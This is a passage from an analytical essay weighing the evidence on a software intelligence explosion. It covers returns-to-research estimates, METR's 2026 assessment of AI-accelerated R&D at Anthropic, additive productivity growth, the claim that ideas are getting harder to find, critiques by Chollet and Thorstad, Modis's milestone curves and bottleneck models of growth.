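If the sum is below zero, growth is slower than linear, and if it is above 1, the result is the runaway equation, which has a finite-time singularity. The equation bears only on the claim that growth accelerates. The philosopher David Thorstad, in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, separates that claim from the claim that the acceleration causes a break in human history.

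Researchers usually combine the exponents into a single number, the returns to research:

r = λ / (1 − φ)

If φ is below 1, r is above 1 exactly when λ + φ is above 1. When research input grows steadily, r is the number of times software efficiency doubles each time the total research done so far doubles. If λ is 1, each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the one before. At r = 1.2 that is 1.8 times as much work, so researchers who have become twice as productive finish it sooner than they finished the last doubling. At r = 0.7 it is 2.7 times as much, so they take longer.

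Suppose that λ is 1 and that the first doubling after full automation takes three months. The table gives the total time since automation.

| Improvement in software | r = 1.2 | r = 1 | r = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 3 months | 3 months | 3 months |
| 4 times | 5.7 months | 6 months | 7 months |
| 32 times | 12 months | 15 months | 30 months |
| about 1,000 times | 19 months | 30 months | 13 years |
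| about 1 million times | 25 months | 5 years | 274 years |
| infinite | 27.5 months | never | never |

An observer would find it hard to tell the columns apart for about the first six months. Even with r at 0.7, software improves 32-fold in two and a half years, which would feel like an explosion at the time. r determines whether doublings get shorter or longer, but not how quickly they do so. If λ is 0.5 and r is still 1.2, the model reaches infinity after 53 months instead of 27.5.

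The fixed stock of computers is a strong assumption, since companies keep buying chips. If hardware grows at a steady percentage rate and r is below 1, automated research eventually settles into exponential growth, with software improving at r/(1 − r) times the rate of hardware. For r = 0.7, software would grow 2.3 times as fast as hardware. A value below 1 rules out a runaway from software alone, but still allows rapid progress.

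### What is r for software?

The simplest way to estimate r is to divide the growth rate of results by the growth rate of research input over a long period, though both rates are hard to measure. If the number of researchers in a field doubles every four years and the efficiency of its programs doubles every three, r is about 1.3.

The best data in *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, by Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, comes from Stockfish, a free chess program whose developers record how many Elo points each improvement adds. Epoch AI converted those points into the amount of extra computing that would have had the same effect, and measured research input by counting the tests that developers ran on proposed changes. It estimated r at 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15, so the threshold of 1 is only slightly more than one standard error away.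 Epoch AI calls this weak evidence against an explosion. Running a test takes computing power as well as an idea, so the estimate does not show how much extra thinkers would achieve with the same machines.

Epoch AI also studied computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and two kinds of problem-solving program, one for logic and one for optimisation. Its median estimate of r was above 1 in all four fields, but none of the results was statistically significant. For each field it had only one average growth rate for software and a count of people publishing papers. The vision data measure how much computing power it takes to train a system, and the reinforcement-learning data measure how many examples a system needs. Neither directly measures how much research a given set of chips can do, which is the quantity the equation uses.

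Epoch AI's estimate for the American economy as a whole is about 0.25, and an earlier one by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues is 0.32. With λ at 1, any value below 0.5 means slower than linear growth on fixed hardware. Research productivity has fallen in many fields, a trend that critics of the explosion argument emphasize. Software research appears to yield unusually high returns by comparison, though Epoch AI does not regard its results as strong evidence that software progress alone could cause an explosion. Software and hardware have historically improved at similar rates, possibly because better chips let people try more ambitious algorithms.

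Estimates for AI itself are no tighter. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* gives estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. Much of the probability lies above 1, but the ranges are very wide and extend below it. The post's main criticism is that input and output are both poorly measured, and it favors experiments over further fitting of old data.

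Tom Davidson, a researcher at the think tank Forethought, and Daniel Eth have argued that full automation of AI research could set off an explosion in software. Davidson's follow-up, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, puts the chance of more than three years of progress in under one year at about 60%, and the chance of more than ten years' worth at about 20%. A "year of progress" here includes the gains that normally come from extra computing, which the explosion would have to match through software alone. The estimates describe very large but finite progress, and Davidson presents them as guesses informed by a model.

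The argument so far treats research labour as the only input, or assumes that experiments expand along with it. According to *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), an explosion also requires that extra labour can largely replace extra computing in research, and the paper's baseline estimate is that it can. If it cannot, the values of r above are too high for fixed hardware. Suppose that doubling either labour or computing for experiments alone produces half as many doublings of output as doubling both. An r of 1.2 measured while both were growing then falls to 0.6 when only labour grows.

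### Twice the pace at Anthropic

Until recently, nobody outside the AI companies could observe the feedback loop directly. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the closest look so far. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, takes no payment from the companies for this work, though they give it access and free use of their models (Chan and Huamani, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, 2026). It assigned the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff to the assessment for eleven weeks. They interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing, staff numbers and use of AI.

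METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. It would not be surprised by a true figure near 1.3 or 3. The published measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the details:

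| Estimate | Pace relative to the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times |
| 95% confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Range across other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

METR offers two explanations for the lower figure in the last row. The index may have underrated Anthropic's earlier models, which would exaggerate the later improvement and weaken the finding considerably. Or other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks, in which case Anthropic's scores are more accurate and the finding would barely be affected.

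In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks the unreleased models' scores rule out an argument one could make from public models alone, that Anthropic made a single leap with its Mythos model and otherwise kept to its old pace. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, another name for the feedback loop.) He also reports that Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher on AI risk, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

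METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. Outsiders cannot check much of this reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers. METR was free to publish its overall conclusions, and it says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so the redactions may not hide anything decisive.

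Anthropic's threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress" is met when the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much, and automation is a plausible cause (Cotra 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). In August, Anthropic told the public that AI had sped up its research by less than a factor of two. The confidential version of its report was less definite, according to Brinsa (2026) in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. Anthropic's central estimate was just under two, but the company considered a figure above two plausible, and METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 times from one indicator. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judges it plausible that the company's mid-July models had already crossed the threshold.

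In early November, Anthropic wrote in a filing for its stock-market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November, the company said it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models rather than what it has observed from current ones. This is useful evidence of what the company's staff expect, but it does not provide a second measurement of faster progress.

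### Ten times the labour

Doubling the pace of progress takes much more than doubling the work of researchers. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version, estimates how much more:

1. Models improve because developers train them with more computing power and because researchers find better algorithms. If computing grows no faster than before, algorithms have to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast for overall progress to double. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3, to allow for doubt about the size of the speed-up and how much of it AI caused.
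2. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas. If labour and experiments matter equally, the labour has to grow by the square of the speed-up in algorithms, which gives a factor of about 4 to 9.
3. Faster progress uses up the easier ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes more labour every month. After several months, the necessary factor may be about 10.

The last figure is close to the twelvefold speed-up that Anthropic's staff informally report from using internal models. Cotra compares it to a researcher getting ten days of work done each day. The agreement is encouraging but not very strong evidence, since people often misjudge how much a tool helps them and several steps in the calculation are uncertain.

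If Cotra is right, a tenfold increase in labour has doubled the pace of research. Those who expect an explosion can point to the enormous amount of useful research AI already does, and sceptics can point to how much of that work goes into making up for scarce experiments and harder ideas.

### What a doubling shows about r

Under the equation for research, METR's finding does not reveal the value of r. Suppose that research labour normally grows by 20% a year, that λ is 1, and that new AI tools double the labour overnight and then stop improving. The pace of progress doubles at once, then declines towards its old level as researchers run through the easier ideas. It is still 1.5 times the old pace after two years and 1.09 times after ten. These figures are the same whatever the value of r. Fields with r at 0.3 and r at 3 have very different normal rates of progress, but the boost and the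 decline are identical relative to those rates.

In the first year after such a boost, progress would average 1.8 times the old pace. At a company whose research labour normally doubles every year, the speedup would fade faster, but progress would still average about 1.6 times the old pace. Both figures are within METR's confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. One year of doubled progress could therefore reflect either a single improvement in tools or the start of a runaway.

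A second doubling would not settle the question either. While AI is taking over the research, the growing share of automated work can keep raising the pace even if r is below 1. That source of acceleration runs out when there is nothing left to automate, and whether the loop can sustain itself matters only then. Cotra warns that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year, but explicitly on the condition that the acceleration compounds.

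The finding is still evidence about the separate links in the loop, which *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) considers in turn. The first link, from better models to more research labour, now looks much stronger than Davidson had thought, because about two years' worth of ordinary progress on the index produced a very large increase in labour. The second link is from more labour to more research effort overall. Progress sped up without faster growth in training compute, which counts against the extreme view that extra labour barely helps unless compute grows with it. But limits on compute could still cap the speed-up at several times today's pace, and the finding does not test that. METR saw no sign of a serious bottleneck in the next twelve months, though it was not confident, and Anthropic redacted the analysis of several specific bottlenecks.

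The third link, from research effort to better models, is the closest to r as Epoch AI estimates it. Davidson argues that anyone who doubts that AI caused the acceleration has to explain it some other way. Unless hiring or computing for experiments also sped up, the remaining explanation is that research yields more than people thought, which would itself make an explosion more likely. Someone who accepts METR's guess of 80%, by contrast, should revise their estimate of the third link only slightly. Davidson ends up moderately more inclined to expect accelerating progress but thinks it "could still go either way".

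The feedback loop in Good's argument is no longer hypothetical, because AI is measurably speeding up AI development. But whether the loop explodes depends on a number that could easily be 0.7 or 1.2. A thousandfold improvement would take 13 years at 0.7 and 19 months at 1.2.

Better data could narrow the range. Investigators would need figures for research labour, experimental computing and software efficiency across several generations of models, to check whether each doubling of efficiency took more or less than twice as much work as the one before. They would have to measure efficiency with something less arbitrary than a benchmark index, because gaining twice as many points a year means twice the growth rate only if each point represents the same percentage improvement. Anthropic keeps the kind of records needed, and METR has examined some of them, but too little is public to do the calculation.

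## Could progress be linear rather than explosive?

A feedback loop does not have to produce explosive progress. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* uses "recursive self-improvement" for loops that run away, loops that merely speed progress up, and loops whose gains quickly fade. Some critics argue that science is already such a loop, since people have used better tools to make better tools for centuries, yet it has improved by roughly constant amounts. In their view, increasing effort only just offsets the rising difficulty of discovery, and AI researchers would face the same difficulty.

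### A constant step each year

The most careful evidence for linear progress concerns total factor productivity, which is how much output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital. Economists estimate it indirectly, as *Is growth linear not exponential* explains, by taking the growth in output, subtracting what extra labour and capital account for, and treating the rest as technology. Since the 1950s, nearly all their models have assumed that productivity grows by a constant percentage. Philippon (2023), in *Additive Growth*, tested that assumption against the simpler one that it grows by a constant amount.

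American productivity, set at 1 in 1947, has since risen by about 0.025 a year. The table continues that pattern from a starting value of 100. The right-hand columns show output per hour, which rises faster because a more productive economy also accumulates more capital. (In the standard model, output per hour is proportional to productivity raised to the power 1.5.)

| Year | Productivity | Growth rate | Output per hour | Yearly gain in output per hour | Growth rate |
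|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 2.5% | 100 | 3.8 | 3.8% |
| 40 | 200 | 1.3% | 283 | 5.3 | 1.9% |
| 80 | 300 | 0.8% | 520 | 6.5 | 1.3% |
| 120 | 400 | 0.6% | 800 | 7.5 | 0.9% |

If growth is additive, and productivity rises each year by 2.5% of its starting level, it takes 40 years to double and another 80 to double again. An economist who expected a constant 2.5% growth rate would see a mysterious slowdown. Economists have puzzled over a slowdown for decades, but additive growth would produce one even if nothing had gone wrong.

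Philippon estimated a trend from the data up to each year, extended it by constant amounts and by constant percentages, and checked both forecasts against what happened. For the United States since 1947, the typical error ten years ahead was about 5% with constant amounts and 6% with constant percentages. Twenty years ahead, it was 7% and 11%. To test whether luck could explain the gap, Philippon simulated 5,000 histories in which growth really was exponential, with random ups and downs. Constant amounts gave better forecasts by as wide a margin as in the real data in only about 2% of those histories, or 4% of the ones that included a slowdown. They also gave better forecasts in all 23 countries with long records. Even in Taiwan, where productivity rose fivefold between 1955 and 2017, the growth was close to a straight line.

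Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, repeated the comparison of additive and exponential growth with a different statistical method and data up to 2022. They began by giving the exponential model a 90% chance of being right. American data barely changed that until the 1970s, after which the additive model's probability rose to nearly 100%. The additive model also did better in all but one of the 23 countries, though the evidence from China was ambiguous because growth there took off around 1980 and sped up again after 2000. Professional forecasters make predictions much like the additive model's.

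This is good evidence but not an independent check, because Philippon worked on both papers and both use the same main data set. Jones and colleagues also concede that they can reject only the strong upward bend of an exponential curve. A curve that bends more gently might fit the data as well as a line does.

With population held constant, the additive model predicts that American GDP in 2060 will be about 1.6 times its 2020 level, while the exponential model predicts about twice the 2020 level. Under additive growth, percentage growth rates fall towards zero in the long run, although people still get richer by a larger amount every year.

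### Straight lines with corners

Philippon found that growth was linear only within eras, with breaks in the trend around 1650, 1830 and 1930. He used British income per person before 1930 and American productivity afterwards.

| Era | Yearly step (1930 level = 100) | Step as a share of the level at the start |
|---|---|---|
| 1650–1830 | 0.105 | about 0.4% |
| 1830–1930 | 0.46 | about 0.9% |
| Since 1930 | 4.18 | about 4% |

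The step became more than four times as large in 1830 and nine times as large in 1930. Philippon connects the 1930 increase with the large-scale use of electricity and the internal combustion engine. The early figures are rough because nobody recorded hours of work, and some of the improvement after 1650 may only mean that people worked longer.

Philippon suggests a simple rule to cover the whole record. Each year there is a small chance, at most about 1%, of a technological revolution that resets the yearly gain in productivity to some share of the current productivity level. Suppose the chance is 1% and the new gain averages 2% of the level, close to the average of the three breaks. Expected productivity, averaged over all possible histories, then eventually grows exponentially at 1% a year, even though productivity in each history grows linearly between revolutions.

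So additive growth within an era is not evidence against a sudden acceleration at its end. Philippon's linear trends, like Hanson's eras of steady growth, do not predict the next break, and anyone who thinks AI will speed up growth as electricity did can accept all of his statistics.

### Eighteen times the researchers

Progress can stay steady even as the world adds researchers if each one contributes less to growth. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) treats growth as the number of researchers multiplied by how much growth each of them produces. In its best-known example, Moore's law, keeping chip density doubling every two years now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017) puts the decline in research productivity at about 6.8% a year, which halves it every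 ten years. An industry that doubles its research staff every ten years will then improve at a constant rate.

Research also appears to have become less productive in other fields. *Against the singularity hypothesis* cites a fall in the number of new drugs approved in America per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research, from over forty in the 1950s to less than one in the 2000s. Between 1971 and 1991, rich countries raised their spending on agricultural research by more than 60%, yet growth in crop yields fell by 15%. The blog Nintil mentions a follow-up study that found the same pattern outside the United States.

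Still, chip density grew exponentially, not linearly, for more than forty years. Bloom and colleagues measure the percentage improvement that each researcher produces, but counting transistors gives the opposite result. Between 1971 and 2014, density doubled about 21 times, a roughly three-million-fold increase, while research effort grew 18-fold. The average researcher in 2014 was therefore adding about 165,000 times as many transistors to each chip as one in 1971. Whether ideas about chips became harder to find depends on whether their value is measured by percentage improvement or by the number of transistors added.

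Guzey and co-authors criticised the original study at length, and Philippon credits them with showing that its conclusion is sensitive to the choice of productivity measure. Researchers also disagree about whether the difficulty lies in finding ideas or in turning them into growth. Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, report that American firms have been getting more patents for a given amount of research, but that firms grow less than they used to for a given amount of patenting. Patents are a doubtful measure of ideas, however, since firms can learn to file more of them without discovering more.

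Falling research productivity does not rule out an explosion in any case. An 18-fold increase in research effort is only about four doublings. Set against 21 doublings of density, that puts r, the returns to research, at about 5, far above the threshold of 1. The standard example of ideas getting harder to find is thus also a field in which returns have been extraordinarily high. (Chip research needs factories and experiments as well as thinkers, so it does not follow that AI could make chip progress explode by thinking.)

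### Chollet's fishing-out model

François Chollet, an AI researcher who created the deep-learning library Keras, applied the idea of rising difficulty to self-improving machines. Chollet (2012), in *The Singularity is not coming*, observed that the number of scientists grew about tenfold every 50 years in the twentieth century, but that physics advanced no more between 1940 and 1990 than in the 50 years before. He explained this with a small simulation:

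1. A new field contains 100 possible discoveries. Each has a random impact and requires a random amount of effort, both between 0 and 100.
2. Researchers arrive one at a time, each with 100 units of effort to spend.
3. Each researcher chooses the remaining discoveries that give the greatest total impact for that effort.

The first researcher had an average impact of 801, the second 310 and the third 246. Chollet concluded that impact declines exponentially, so exponentially growing effort produces linear progress. An AI that improved itself on a fixed set of computers would slow almost to a standstill, and would make linear progress only if people kept multiplying its resources.

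But the impacts in the simulation don't decline exponentially. If they did, each would be the same fraction of the one before, and the third researcher would have achieved about 120. Under Chollet's assumptions, total impact grows roughly as the square root of total effort, so four times the effort gives twice the progress, until about two-thirds of the field's possible impact has been used up. Until then, exponentially growing effort yields exponential progress at half the rate. An AI whose research speed was proportional to what it had already discovered would progress linearly on fixed computers, because its r would be 0.5. Linear self-improvement is therefore possible in this model if resources stay fixed, but growing resources would make progress exponential.

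Chollet wrote that he had no time to gather data and told readers to treat the model as something from "a random blog". He later added a note saying that a 2018 article by Patrick Collison and Michael Nielsen supplied the data.

Chollet's 2017 essay "The impossibility of intelligence explosion" extended the argument from science to civilisation. He argued that people with books, computers and institutions already form a self-improving system, and that it has produced only "measurably linear progress". Armies, investors and robot factories also use their existing resources to gain more, but bottlenecks and opponents slow them all. More recently, in AI Podcast's *Scientific Progress is Not Exponential*, he agreed that people can accelerate any problem-solving process, but said that improving one part turns another into the bottleneck.

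Yudkowsky answered the essay passage by passage in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which he founded. He thought a glance at world GDP refutes the claim about civilisation. GDP data do refute it over ten thousand years, since no straight line fits both ancient and modern growth. For recent decades GDP is weaker evidence, because it also rises with population and capital, and Philippon's results suggest that the technological part of its growth has been close to linear.

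Yudkowsky broadly agreed with Chollet about recent science, but he blamed the scientists. Human institutions waste effort, and every new researcher has to spend years learning what earlier ones knew, whereas a machine could copy it. His best example is Go. People had built up knowledge of the game over many generations, more than any individual could have reinvented alone. AlphaGo Zero, which learned only by playing against itself, surpassed all of it in three days. Progress had been slow because of the players, even though much about the game remained to be discovered. But a Go program can play millions of games and get the result of each one immediately. In medicine or physics, a researcher often has to wait for an experiment, and a faster mind would wait just as long. Yudkowsky allowed for some of this when he guessed that running AI researchers' brains a thousand times faster might speed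 up progress only 50-fold.

### When a curve looks like a line

In the 1998 debate, Hanson gave two examples of people becoming cleverer without progress speeding up. Average IQ scores rose a great deal but steadily during the twentieth century, as people found better ways to think and teach. Computers made engineers far more capable for decades, yet Moore's law did not accelerate, because their design tasks became harder too. He compared this to schooling, where teachers cover the most valuable concepts first and later years add less.

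The engineers are a good example, and Bloom and colleagues' figures support Hanson. IQ is a poor example because a score mainly shows where someone ranks. Test designers set the average at 100 and choose the spread, so gains from 100 to 110 and from 110 to 120 need not represent equal increases in thinking ability. A steady rise in scores could therefore correspond to an accelerating or slowing rise in ability.

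Many measures of progress can make exponential growth look linear, as happens on any logarithmic scale. Elo ratings in chess are logarithmic, since every 400 points multiplies a player's odds of winning by ten. A program that gains 100 points a year improves linearly in Elo, while its odds against a fixed opponent multiply by about 1.8 every year. The judgment that physics advanced "about as well" in two half-centuries also relies on a scale, and nobody knows whether that scale is linear, logarithmic or something else.

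One of David Thorstad's main arguments in *Against the singularity hypothesis* is that intelligence grows much more slowly than the hardware that supports it. He cites a survey by Neil Thompson and colleagues of chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil reservoir modelling. In each field, exponential increases in computing power produced only linear improvements. Similarly, the number of transistors in the best circuits rose 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

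The survey's straight lines have other explanations. In weather forecasting, chaos alone would produce a straight line, because each tenfold improvement in precision extends the forecast by the same number of days. In chess, the line is partly a product of the Elo scale. If each doubling of computing power adds a fixed number of points, then a steady gain in points from better code amounts to exponential growth in the software's efficiency, which is the quantity used in the research equation.

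Believers in an explosion must choose a scale that suits the question, not just one that curves upwards. Neither an Elo rating nor an impression of how clever a system seems is a suitable measure for research that speeds up further research.

### What Thorstad's critique establishes

Thorstad disputes the claim that AI will improve itself at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He says such extraordinary growth requires extraordinary evidence, and gives four reasons to doubt it: ideas get harder to find, a single slow component can hold back the rest, physical resources run out, and performance grows more slowly than computing power. He accepts that growth may be very fast for a while, but objects to assuming that it will continue through many rounds of self-improvement.

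Thorstad then examines the two best-known philosophical defences. Chalmers supported the proportionality thesis by arguing that a fairly small difference in ability allowed Alan Turing to design a computer, while an average human could design nothing much. Thorstad replies that one case from the earliest days of computing, when easy discoveries were still available, is no evidence about the hundredth round of improvement. He adds that Turing's success wasn't due to intelligence alone, since many equally intelligent people could not have designed a computer. Both criticisms are right. Chalmers's argument shows how an explosion could happen but gives almost no reason to think that returns would hold up long enough.

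In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom modeled the speed of improvement as the design effort applied divided by "recalcitrance", the effort needed for each unit of improvement. He gave several reasons to expect low recalcitrance. Thorstad finds some of them plausible but too weak. For example, an AI could read the whole Library of Congress, but humanity already has access to it. He thinks others, such as the possibility of a single brilliant software insight, only restate the hope that an explosion will happen.

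To get hyperbolic growth, Bostrom also supposed that recalcitrance, which he defined as the effort needed for each unit of improvement, falls in proportion as intelligence rises. He drew on Moore's law, imagining a system that doubled in capacity every 18 months with roughly constant effort. Thorstad points out that the effort actually rose 18-fold, and concludes that recalcitrance was increasing. But that conclusion confuses percentage gains with absolute gains. For transistors, the effort per unit of improvement fell about 165,000-fold, even after allowing for the extra researchers. Correcting for the rise in effort makes the growth in Bostrom's equation a little less steep, but it still runs away to infinity.

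Thorstad's other objection to the same passage is much stronger. Bostrom's argument requires that intelligence, not the number of transistors, doubled every 18 months, and he gives no evidence that it did. As long as nobody can say what it would mean for intelligence to double, the history of hardware can't support his equation.

METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, has grown exponentially for years, and recently faster than before. Thorstad had written that nobody had supplied a plausible measure of AI performance that shows consistent exponential growth, but this one does. METR also found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast in 2026 as in the preceding period. A different scale could make the speed-up look larger or smaller on both measures. But no reasonable scale would make the past two years fit Chollet's 2012 description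 of AI progress since the 1950s as slow and "noticeably" linear.

### Researchers who multiply

The historical evidence also comes from a time when the number of researchers depended on births, schools and budgets. If AI does the research, improvements to the AI also enlarge the research workforce.

Suppose a fixed number of researchers improves a technology by 2.5 units a year, starting from 100. After 80 years it reaches 300. If the number of researchers instead grows in proportion to the technology, and each remains as productive as before, the technology improves by 2.5 units in the first year and by 5 units a year once it reaches 200. This is exponential growth of 2.5% a year, and it brings the technology to about 720 after 80 years, even though ideas are no easier to find than in the first case.

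Thorstad anticipated a version of this reply. He compares research to fishing in a pond where the easily caught fish go first, leaving fish that are harder to catch, even for artificial anglers. He is right about that, but if each catch makes it possible to add more anglers, the total catch can keep growing even as each angler catches less. The outcome depends on whether the anglers multiply faster than the fish become scarce, which r measures.

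For the economy as a whole, the critics have the stronger case. American productivity grew linearly even though the number of researchers rose, so new ideas must have become harder to find. This fits the low estimates of r for the whole economy. For AI software, r could be above or below 1, and neither the productivity record nor the history of physics is enough to determine which.

Economic data could reveal an acceleration in growth soon after it began. Philippon calculates that with growth of 2% a year and ordinary measurement error, it takes at least ten years to tell an exponential curve from a line. By the same formula, it would take only one year if growth were 20%. But the break of 1930 came several decades after the inventions that caused it, so AI research could accelerate for some time while national productivity kept growing linearly.

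## Could growth hit a ceiling?

AI research cannot keep speeding itself up forever, because nothing physical can grow without limit. Critics who expect a ceiling note that technologies may follow S-curves, slow tasks may hold back fast ones, and the laws of physics and mathematics restrict every machine. Any of these would prevent infinite growth, but a great deal can happen before growth stops.

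### Twenty-eight milestones

Modis (2024), in *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity*, applies the logistic curve, which he regards as the pattern of natural growth, to the whole history of the universe. For a study in 2002, he had collected lists of turning points from thirteen sources and merged them into 28 milestones. They begin with the Big Bang and end with the Internet and the sequencing of the human genome, which he dates to about 1995. He then estimated how much complexity each milestone had added to the world:

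1. A milestone's importance is the complexity it adds, multiplied by the length of the quiet period before the next milestone.
2. Every event on the list is of the greatest importance, so Modis treats them all as equally important.
3. The complexity a milestone adds is therefore inversely proportional to the gap that follows it. A milestone with 50 quiet years after it added twice as much as one with 100.

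Modis fitted both an exponential and a logistic curve to the results. Each curve implies dates for the milestones to come.

| Milestone | Exponential curve | Logistic curve |
|---|---|---|
| 29th | 2009 | 2033 |
| 30th | 2015 | 2078 |
| 31st | 2018 | 2146 |
| 32nd | 2020 | 2270 |
| 33rd | 2021 | 2515 |

Modis sees nothing since the 1990s comparable to the Internet, DNA or nuclear energy, so the five milestones that the exponential curve predicted are missing. He concludes that complexity is now at its peak and will soon decline. Because a logistic curve is symmetrical, it predicts roughly the past in reverse, with the gaps between milestones getting longer.

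The missing milestones refute a more extreme claim than most believers in a singularity make. Modis's curve rises exponentially with the number of milestones rather than with time. Each gap between milestones is a little less than half as long as the one before, so the curve puts infinitely many milestones before about 2022. That is a finite-time singularity, and its date has passed. Ray Kurzweil, who used the same 28 milestones to argue for a singularity, expected it around 2045.

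The evidence for the logistic curve is also thin. Modis writes that the two curves fit about equally well except at the latest point, the 45-year gap between a cluster of events around 1950 (including the transistor, nuclear energy and the structure of DNA) and the Internet. The exponential curve requires a gap of about 29 years. If Modis had dated the last milestone to the late 1970s, when personal computers and genetically engineered insulin appeared, the gap would have roughly fit the exponential curve.

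Such choices matter because Modis measures only the gaps between events. One of his milestones combines the invention of zero, the fall of Rome and the Muslim conquests, which were centuries apart. Another includes the origin of sex among microorganisms and has the same weight as the Internet. Modis answers part of this objection by pointing out that the fit barely changes without the Big Bang and the galaxies, or even without everything before humans. But the two curves differ only at the recent end, where a single decision about dates can change which one fits better.

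He suggests that a cluster of advances in AI, robotics and other fields might qualify as the 2033 milestone. If historians instead date the arrival of powerful AI to the mid-2020s, it will have come about 30 years after the Internet. The exponential curve predicted a gap of 14 years, and the logistic curve predicted 38.

Modis also argues from physics, expecting complexity in any closed system to rise and then fall as disorder increases. For example, a cup of coffee with cream is easy to describe when the cream sits on top and when it is fully mixed, but is most complex in between. This may well be true of the universe, but it doesn't place the peak in this century. The Earth is also not a closed system, since it receives energy from the Sun, and Modis himself describes the world his milestones cover as open.

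A levelling curve could still be bad news. The Nobel-winning biochemist Paul Boyer, who supplied one of the thirteen lists, expected the next two milestones to be human devastation of the environment and then the disappearance of humans. Modis thinks some scientists would find those events more plausible for 2033 and 2078 than a singularity, though he considers technological achievements more realistic.

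### The same start, ten times apart

Even when a process is certain to follow an S-curve, its ceiling is hard to estimate from early growth. Suppose two quantities start at 1 and initially double every year, but one has a ceiling of 1,000 and the other a ceiling of 10,000.

| Year | Ceiling of 1,000 | Ceiling of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 7.9 | 8.0 |
| 5 | 31 | 32 |
| 8 | 204 | 250 |
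| 10 | 506 | 929 |
| 12 | 804 | 2,906 |
| 15 | 970 | 7,662 |
| 20 | 999 | 9,905 |

After five years, both quantities have grown more than thirtyfold and still differ by less than 3%. A forecaster would need very accurate measurements to tell them apart, and data on technology are rarely that accurate. By year 10, the difference is obvious, but the lower curve is already more than halfway to its ceiling.

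In this example, a tenfold higher ceiling delays the halfway point by only 3.3 years, the time a quantity that doubles every year takes to grow tenfold. Forecasters can therefore be nearly right about when growth will slow even if they are badly wrong about how large the quantity will become.

The logistic curve is therefore a reason to expect that growth will end, but not that it will end soon. A critic who argues for a low ceiling has to identify what will stop the growth.

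### Weak links

Many economists think the tasks that machines do badly will limit growth. In 1986, the space shuttle Challenger broke apart because cold weather had stiffened a rubber seal called an O-ring, and the quality of every other part made no difference. The economist Michael Kremer named a theory of production after that seal. *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) explains that the slowest or most fragile part of a complicated process limits the whole. Economists call such a part a weak link, which is one kind of bottleneck.

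How much a weak link matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily people replace one thing with another when relative prices change. A product that gets cheaper takes a growing share of total spending if the elasticity is above one, but a shrinking share if it is below one, because people can't use the cheaper product in place of the other things they need.

Suppose that the elasticity is one half and that machines take over tasks which account for nine tenths of spending. Let a be the amount of work done on those tasks and b the amount done on all the others, each as a multiple of today's level. Total output, also as a multiple of today's, is then

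output = 1 / (0.9/a + 0.1/b)

If the machines do ten times as much work and everything else stays the same, output rises to 5.3 times today's level. With a hundred times as much work, it rises to 9.2 times. With infinitely fast machines, 0.9/a would be zero and output would be ten times today's level, the most it can reach.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, give the general formula. If infinitely productive machines take over tasks that make up a share s of the economy, and the elasticity is σ, output multiplies by

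(1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

| Share of the economy automated | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (software) | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| one third (all cognitive work) | 1.2 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| 90% | 2.7 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 99% | 7.2 | 100 | 1,000,000 |

Free and unlimited software would thus add only about 1% or 2% to American output if σ is 0.5 or less. Infinitely productive machines for all cognitive work would add about 19% if σ is 0.3, the value that Jones and Tonetti prefer. They cite estimates of about 0.3 to 0.7 for how easily capital replaces labour, and argue that the elasticity between individual tasks must be lower still. They also point out that computers' share of American income has fallen from about 4.3% to 3% since 2000 despite enormous growth in computing power, as one would expect if the elasticity is below one.

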